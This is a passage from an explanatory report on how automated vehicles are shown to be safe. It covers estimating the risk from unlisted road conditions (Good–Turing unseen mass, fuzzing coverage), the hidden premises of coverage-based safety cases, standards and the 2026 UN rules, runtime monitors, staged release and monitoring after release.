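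The person or software sorting the recordings must also be able to decide that a scenario fits none of the existing types. Otherwise, collecting more data will never reveal a missing type. The only example based on real data has six types of city scenario, which researchers defined by hand before fitting the recordings to them. Hauer and colleagues point out that this prevents the discovery of new types.

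They also warn against collecting more data in the wrong place. Recordings from flat country are unlikely to contain scenarios that are common in the mountains, so the resulting limit would be valid only for flat country, even if the vehicle later drove on mountain roads.

### Testing software as if looking for species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs for another and watches for errors such as crashes. In its main example, each "species" is a path that an input can take through the tested program's code.

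The tested program processes JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate was below one in a million. The program didn't crash during a week of testing.

Böhme argues that if no input has exposed an error so far, the unseen mass is also an upper bound on the chance that the next one will. He counts two inputs that follow the same path as different species if only one of them exposes an error. Until the first error is found, every input that would expose one therefore belongs to an undiscovered species.

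The argument is sound, but the simpler 3/n rule gives a much lower limit on the failure rate under the same assumptions. After 24 hours, that limit is about 0.024 in a million, roughly 30 times lower than the Good–Turing estimate. The 3/n limit is lower whenever more than three species have appeared exactly once. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether a search is still finding new species than for setting an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures.

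Ecologists also estimate the total number of species, which is harder. The formula Böhme uses adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. For the JPEG program, this gives a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours but about 5,200 after 24. The 24-hour estimate was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. After 24 hours, the display showed 98% of paths covered, but the true figure was below 95%.

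One reason for caution is that the fuzzer doesn't sample at random from a fixed distribution. It modifies inputs that have led to new paths, so discoveries can come in bursts. Ten minutes into the test, Böhme's method predicted that the share of program statements covered would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% over the next five minutes, but the share reached 83.3%. He expects this bias to shrink as discoveries slow down, and his later forecasts were much more accurate. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research finding that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in this kind of fuzzing.

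Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose two ways to check estimates of how much of a program's code an input can reach. They plan to generate large programs for which they know the true amount, then see whether 12 estimators recover it. On 32 real programs, where nobody knows the true amount, they plan to group the same test results into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 minutes and an hour. The choice of interval is arbitrary, so an estimate that changes substantially with it is probably unreliable.

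Even a reliable estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors its checks can detect. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. The estimate also assumes that each kind of input is as common in use as it was in the test. This is seldom true of fuzzing, so a very low chance of finding an error by fuzzing may not mean a very low chance of failure for users.

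### What counts as a kind

Unlike a path through a program, a road surprise has no definition that a computer can apply, so the Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on how the tester sorts surprises into kinds. If the tester calls all 1,000 surprises "object on the road", no kind appears only once and the estimated unseen mass is 0%. If the tester records the color, position and make of every object, every surprise is unique and the estimate is 100%.

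This also affects Koopman's example. If someone sorted his 100,000 kinds of surprise into 100 equally common families of 1,000 kinds each, a billion miles of testing would produce about ten surprises from each family. The estimated unseen mass would drop from 99% to nearly zero, although the road and the car had not changed.

Which estimate is right depends on how widely a repair applies. The family is the right unit if fixing the car's response to one fallen sofa also fixes its response to every other large object. Otherwise, the tester needs finer kinds, because each kind should be homogeneous in Hamlet and Taylor's sense. For a neural network, developers could check this by retraining on some members of a family and testing on others. Without such evidence, the unseen mass may be low only because the tester used broad categories.

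Hauer and colleagues raise the related problem that when software forms the types automatically, the number of types can depend on the measure of similarity it uses. One precaution is to calculate the unseen mass at several levels of detail and report all the results.

Sorting mistakes also affect the estimate, because it depends on the rarest kinds of surprise. If five of 1,000 common surprises are each given a unique but wrong label, the estimated unseen mass rises by half a percentage point. A surprise that nobody notices, such as a scooter rider whom the detector takes for a pedestrian, lowers the estimate because it is never counted. The estimate therefore covers only the kinds of surprise that the car or its developers can recognise.

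### How precise the estimates are

The Good–Turing estimate can be wrong by more than a safety target allows. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a general guarantee for the unseen mass. The probability that it exceeds its expected value by ε or more, after n observations, is at most

e^(−ε²n).

For 95% confidence, ε is about the square root of 3/n. With 1,000 observations, the difference could still be as large as 5.5 percentage points, and with a million it could be 0.17 points. To show with the same confidence that the difference is less than one in a million, a tester would need about three trillion observations. By the 3/n rule, only three million failure-free trials are needed to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

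The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual difference is often much smaller than it allows. But a tester lacks the evidence about rare kinds needed to assume a favorable distribution. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) uses the estimate to decide when a data-sorting program should stop searching, but warns that relying on it alone could stop the search too early because the estimate varies so much in small samples.

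An estimate of zero is especially easy to misread. Suppose testers have recorded 100,000 situations and every kind has appeared at least twice. The Good–Turing estimate is then 0%, but a condition that arises once in a million situations had a 90% chance of never appearing. It would be safer to treat those situations as an independent check of a finished list, because the 3/n rule would still allow unlisted kinds a total probability of up to three in 100,000.

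*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops a less biased estimator and compares it with Good–Turing on simulated distributions. Better estimators can make better use of the observations, but two worlds that differ only in a condition rarer than one in a million will usually produce identical samples of 1,000, which no formula can tell apart. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about reliability models, which they thought were limited by too little evidence rather than poor mathematics.

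### From unseen to unsafe

Recent applications use unseen mass to warn where a model lacks data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to conditions that appear in the data, but too rarely for the model to be reliable. The tester chooses a minimum number of examples and estimates how much of real operation falls in conditions with fewer. In Koopman's case with 100 kinds, almost every kind has been seen after a billion miles, but about 46% of surprises belong to kinds with fewer than ten examples. If developers need ten examples to repair a fault, the unseen mass understates the remaining problem.

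The estimate isn't always accurate on real data. *Forking* used it to predict how often a language model would meet a text continuation that was missing from its training data. The prediction closely followed how this rate changed with the number of times the preceding text had appeared in training, but was too low overall.

Unseen conditions contribute u·rᵤ to the total risk, where u is the unseen mass and rᵤ is the failure rate in those conditions. Even a perfect estimate of u would leave rᵤ unknown, and rᵤ may be low for a car that slows down for anything unfamiliar. Testers can learn something about rᵤ from the car's first encounter with each kind of condition, when that kind was still new to it. If a car handled 300 first encounters in random operation without a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate in first encounters. With an unseen mass of 0.1%,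 unseen conditions would then add less than 0.001% to the total risk.

This calculation assumes that the conditions the car has yet to meet will be no harder than the first 300 were when it first met them. The later conditions will tend to be rarer, because common ones usually appear early, but nobody can tell from the first 300 whether they will also be more dangerous. The developers must also score those 300 encounters before adding any to the training data, and count successes as carefully as failures.

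## Can coverage support a claim about the remaining risk in a safety case?

Before releasing an automated vehicle, its developers use the safety case to argue that the risk left after testing is acceptable. The simplest argument from coverage has three steps:

1. The tests included every condition on the list.
2. In each condition, the vehicle failed no more often than the limit allows.
3. The remaining risk in service is therefore acceptable.

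The conclusion doesn't follow unless five further premises are true:

- The list is complete.
- Each slice is homogeneous enough for its test result to predict its failure rate in use.
- Combinations of listed conditions add no danger of their own.
- The developers know how often each condition occurs in use.
- The vehicle stays inside its operational design domain (ODD).

Coverage of 100% establishes none of these premises. The table uses invented numbers for a robotaxi service that passed every slice test to show how much can depend on the premises.

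| Part of the service | Share of drives | Dangerous failures in that part | Contribution per million drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions, as tested | 99.8% | 4 in a million | 4 |
| Untested combinations | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Unlisted conditions | 0.05% | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Outside the ODD | 0.05% | 1 in 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | | 20 |

The tested conditions account for 99.8% of the drives but only a fifth of the dangerous failures. If the acceptable limit were 10 dangerous failures per million drives, the developers would report 4 and release a vehicle that has 20, even though every test result was correct.

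### Evidence for the premises

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. They consider it hard to claim with certainty that a list of hazards is complete, except in trivial cases, so their templates rely on indirect evidence. Qualified people carry out the hazard analysis, include the hazards of earlier systems, and keep reviewing the result during design and at fixed points after release. The developers can also make a table linking every known hazard to a safety requirement, but the table will look full even if a hazard is missing.

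The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Experts at two workshops suggested many of them, including "Impossible to identify all hazardous events". The proposed remedy is to simulate possible accident sequences. Simulation can produce sequences that nobody foresaw, but only from the objects and behaviours someone has put into the simulator. The list of defeaters may have gaps too. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that anyone who doubts the reviewers also has reason to doubt that they found all the weak points.

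To show that a slice is homogeneous enough, developers can put an upper bound on how much its mix of cases might change between testing and use. If no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the slice's failure rate in use is at most k times its rate in the test. With k = 3, a rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.3%. Developers could estimate k by comparing the test data with random recordings from several cities and seasons. The bound doesn't cover kinds of cases missing from the test data, because no value of k is large enough for them.

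Developers can address combinations of conditions by testing pairs or triples, or by analysing whether two conditions affect the vehicle in unrelated ways. That analysis has to include the whole vehicle, because fog that delays detection by a second and ice that doubles the braking distance may each be manageable alone but cause a collision together.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a more unusual combination. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still struck them. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and dragged them along the road as it pulled over. It might have passed separate tests of emergency braking and pulling over, because the extra danger came from pulling over with a person underneath. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak accident.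 Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just struck a pedestrian shouldn't move until it has located them.

Small risks can also add up even if they don't interact. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers usually assess hazards one at a time, and ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, doesn't explicitly require them to calculate the total risk. If 500 hazards each cause one injury per 100 million hours, together they cause five injuries per million hours. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends adding the risks together.

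Recorded driving can show how often conditions occurred, but an automated vehicle may change those frequencies. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that people might behave differently around a vehicle once they know it is autonomous. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop and begin stepping out in front of them three times as often, that condition needs three times the weight it had in recordings of human drivers.

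Safety cases used to rely on a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather, to keep the vehicle inside its domain. A driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits. It also needs an acceptably safe response when something forces it out of the domain at short notice, such as a downpour on a day that was forecast to be sunny.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by gaps in the requirements or by technical limits, such as a sensor's range. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

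| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Check that this remains true | Improve the vehicle or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Nothing to repair | Search for these scenarios and show that those still unknown carry little risk |

A scenario can move between these groups even when nothing on the road changes. Waymo's August 2025 software release made some school-bus encounters hazardous, and nobody knew this at first.

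*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers need enough confidence that the risk from unknown scenarios won't violate any acceptance criterion. They don't have to list the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, which would be impossible. Full coverage of the known scenarios doesn't provide this confidence, but random driving without failures or a low estimate of the unseen mass can provide some.

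Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 still relies on developers being able to find and fix enough hazards before release. That may be impossible if much of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare hazards. The standard allows for improvements after release, but it calls for the risk to be acceptable from the first day.

UL 4600 allows more uncertainty at release. Developers who follow it must define safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether claims in the safety case remain true in service. They must also use what they learn in the field to find and reduce new risks. The standard lists many unusual conditions to consider, but developers define what "safe" means and argue that they have achieved it.

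The two standards differ less than this contrast might suggest. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that ISO 21448 also requires developers to keep the risk acceptable during operation. The standards differ mainly on how sure developers can be at release that the risk is acceptable.

### Safety without a complete list

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, think the problem begins with the definition of safety. Existing definitions focus on reducing risk from identified hazards, often within a stated environment. But a vehicle on public roads will meet hazards that nobody identified and may leave the environment its developers described. Koopman and Widen would therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout the vehicle's life, and remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition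 of a safety case.

A constraint can apply to situations that nobody listed. One of their examples is a rule that a robotaxi must leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates. The developers don't have to imagine every emergency in which this rule would help, but they must make sure the vehicle recognises fire engines.

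Constraints can also apply to how harm is distributed. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject it despite the lower total. Checking such a constraint requires separate figures for pedestrians, so slices are important to this proposal.

A set of constraints is also a list, and it may be incomplete too. Koopman and Widen accept that some requirements can't be known in advance, such as those from future court rulings, and want developers to keep updating vehicles in service. Their definition doesn't provide evidence about unlisted conditions, but it would prevent a developer from calling a vehicle safe merely because the safety case had left those conditions out. They also want to change the text of the standards because they expect companies seeking cheap compliance to read the existing definitions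 as narrowly as they can.

Loba and colleagues keep the established definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but they want developers to separate the argument that the risk is low from the reasons for trusting that argument. In the risk argument, a developer might write that the vehicle met its limit in each of 40 conditions. In the "soundness argument", the developer would explain how they dealt with uncertainty, for example through independent reviews and a search for defeaters. This would be a natural place to state the five premises of the coverage argument.

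They call an argument sound if experts in the field judge that its remaining uncertainty is low enough. The experts may all overlook the same condition, but an outside assessor can use the argument to see and challenge what the developer assumed.

The same proposal sets acceptance criteria both for individual scenarios and for the vehicle's overall record in operation. Developers can test the coverage argument by comparing the two. If the scenario results predict four dangerous failures per million drives but the fleet has 20, at least one premise of the argument must be false. Loba and colleagues leave the connection between the two kinds of criteria for further research.

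### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must have an audited safety management system, and their simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. After release, manufacturers must continuously monitor the vehicles' performance and report on it.

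The rules exist in two versions because they belong to two international agreements. Countries that follow the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement. WAM reported that the rules would take effect about a month after the vote, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027.

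A high coverage score won't be enough for approval under these rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, quotes the record of a UN meeting in March 2026. There, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Scenario coverage can still be part of the evidence, and manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

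EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of automated vehicles. Loba and colleagues cite it as requiring manufacturers to supply a structured safety argument. They add that claiming to have followed the rules and standards is a poor substitute for explaining how the evidence shows that the vehicle is safe.

There is still a good case for scenario tests in approval. They are repeatable, every manufacturer can face the same ones, and they can include dangerous events that random driving would almost never produce. A vehicle that repeatedly hits a dummy child in a fair test shouldn't be on the road, however good the rest of its safety case is. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the UN rules for setting uniform performance requirements and testing. That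 supports having common tests, but not treating a pass on all of them as proof of low risk.

Officials were already discussing additions in October 2026. The European Commission proposed, among other things, an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan would have been useful in San Francisco's power cut. NHTSA submitted a document whose potential chapters include emergency responders, remote assistance and road works. Waymo's failures had already involved all three, so regulators also add to their list of concerns as they gain experience.

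Another proposal, from June, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This would help an assessor judge a coverage score, because a simulated test in fog is weak evidence if the simulator models fog badly.

### Detecting trouble during the drive

Developers can also have a vehicle monitor itself as it drives, to protect it against conditions they never tested. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor checks for conditions in which the neural network is known to perform badly, such as bad weather. A health monitor checks the network's internal activity for signs of trouble. A behaviour monitor checks whether the network's inputs and outputs stay within set limits.

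A monitor is useful only if the developers can define a region of operation that is safe, large enough to be practical, and easier to check than the network. The vehicle must also detect that it is leaving this region while it still has time to recover. Even a good monitor can miss some errors. For example, a tiny change in the image may sharply change the network's output but leave it inside the permitted region.

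Some monitors depend on the same taxonomy as the tests. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose one for a self-parking car. They begin with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes to measurable attributes like rain, fog, light and speed. While the car is moving, a statistical model combines the current values of these attributes with uncertainty about the network and its data to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly.

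This is a sensible improvement on a confidence score that doesn't include the weather. But this part of the estimate would not change under an unlisted condition that affects none of the measured attributes.

The boundaries of the attributes can also be wrong. Under example rules that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance learned from simulated drives, a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather can be both inside and outside its ODD. The printed rules probably lack an upper speed limit in one place. Even with that limit added, the car would be inside its ODD at 40 and 60 km/h but outside it at 50. This gap is more likely a quirk of the simulated data than a real safety limit.

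A monitor that compares predictions with observations doesn't need every condition to be named in advance. In one approach that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss, the vehicle predicts what its sensors should report next. If one sensor's reading differs from the prediction, that sensor may be at fault, but if many differ, something unexpected has probably happened in the scene. Suppose a detector mistakes an electric-scooter rider for a pedestrian. In half a second, a pedestrian at 5 km/h moves 0.7 metres, while a rider at 25 km/h moves 3.5 metres. The mismatch could reveal the mistake even if nobody had listed scooters, but not while the rider was waiting at the kerb.

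Networks can also fail to learn that a feature matters. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. The network might then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. A monitor that relies on the same data could miss the same cases.

### Testing the detectors

To test a detector of unfamiliar inputs, somebody has to choose which unfamiliar inputs to show it. This repeats the original problem, because the detector might recognise every anomaly in its test set and still miss those that nobody thought to include.

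Good results on anomalies chosen for testing don't show how a detector will handle ordinary inputs. SMIRK never braked for the artificial shapes in its tests, but its anomaly detector rejected many images of the construction worker.

Developers can make the test harder by reserving a random selection of anomaly types for the final test. The result shows how well the detector handles types that weren't used in development, but all of them still come from the developers' collection. To find anomalies outside that collection, people would have to review a random sample of drives in which the detector raised no alarm. This takes a lot of work. If unlisted conditions arise on 0.05% of drives, a reviewer would have to check about 2,000 drives, on average, to find one example.

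Combining a detector with other information can introduce a new dependence on a list. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues considered it plausible that a check against GPS position could cut false detections of traffic lights by 80%. Such a check would presumably reject detections where the map shows no light, so it could also reject a real but temporary light at a construction site.

### Getting to safety

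Detecting a problem helps only if the vehicle responds safely. The usual response to leaving the ODD is a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. Loba and colleagues set out the safety argument for automated trucks that drive between depots on motorways and must not operate in heavy snow. The developers have to show that the truck measures the snowfall correctly, recognises that it has left its ODD, and carries out the manoeuvre.

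The general template in this example lacks the claim about carrying out the manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues add the missing claim and treat its absence as a flaw in the template, since any such framework will have some flaws. A safety argument can be incomplete in the same way as a taxonomy.

Stopping can create its own dangers. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, and Koopman and Widen call stopped robotaxis that block emergency vehicles a "poster child" for this problem. They also mention a group of robotaxis stranded after a concert elsewhere in the area overloaded the mobile phone network. Stopping can therefore be a safe response for one car but a poor one when 20 cars do it on the same street.

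False alarms matter for the same reason. In every million drives, the invented robotaxi service has 500 outside its ODD, and ten of those end in a dangerous failure. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the 500 and stops the car, and one stop in 1,000 causes a dangerous failure. The 450 stops then cause about 0.5 dangerous failures and the 50 missed drives cause one, so the total falls from ten to about 1.5.

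If the monitor also stops the car by mistake on 1% of other drives, those 10,000 or so stops add another ten failures, which cancels the benefit. The false-alarm rate has to be much lower, or stopping has to be much safer. The detection rate also has to be as high on real drives as in testing. If the monitor detects 90% of the chosen test cases but only 30% of real departures from the ODD, about seven dangerous failures remain even without any false alarms.

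### Staged release

Since some problems will appear only in service, developers can begin with few vehicles and tight restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limited deployment as a response to several of the doubts in their templates, including uncertainty about how often a neural network will fail. They add that developers must justify any extra risk during this period.

Suppose the robotaxi company begins with 100 cars that each make 20 drives a day. In 150 days, they make 300,000 drives. From their figure of four dangerous failures per million drives, the developers would expect about one failure, but the true rate of 20 per million would produce about six. If their figure were right, the chance of seeing six or more would be less than 0.2%, so six failures would give the developers strong reason to stop and investigate. A fleet of 5,000 cars would have had about 300 dangerous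 failures in the same period.

This evidence applies only to the conditions of the first stage. Moving from quiet streets to motorways changes how often each condition occurs and may add new ones. A larger fleet can also cause problems that a small one never has, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut.

The people near the first vehicles also bear more of the risk. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 incidents occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district of San Francisco with many emergency calls, and that companies continued testing there. Developers choosing a location for a staged release should therefore consider who will be exposed as well as how much they can learn.

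### Monitoring after release

Safety performance indicators can show that a premise has stopped being true. For the automated trucks, Loba and colleagues suggest measuring how often a truck fails to recognise heavy snow. If the rate is too high, the developers might change the sensors or restrict where the truck can drive.

The truck can't measure this by itself, because it has no record of snow it failed to recognise. The developers would need independent information, such as weather records or human review of the video. Loba and colleagues also allow developers to respond by adjusting the indicator's threshold. That may be reasonable if the original threshold was a poor guess, but a company could also do it to keep a real problem out of the safety case.

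Indicators based on outcomes, such as collisions, hard braking or requests for remote help, count events whatever their cause, so they can include the effects of a condition that nobody listed. An indicator for a specific condition, such as snow, can't reveal a problem with an unlisted one.

However, these totals can hide a rare problem just as an average test score can. If an unlisted condition arises on 0.05% of otherwise typical drives and doubles the amount of hard braking on them, the fleet's total rises by only 0.05%. That change is too small to notice, so engineers also have to examine individual events, particularly those that fit none of their categories.
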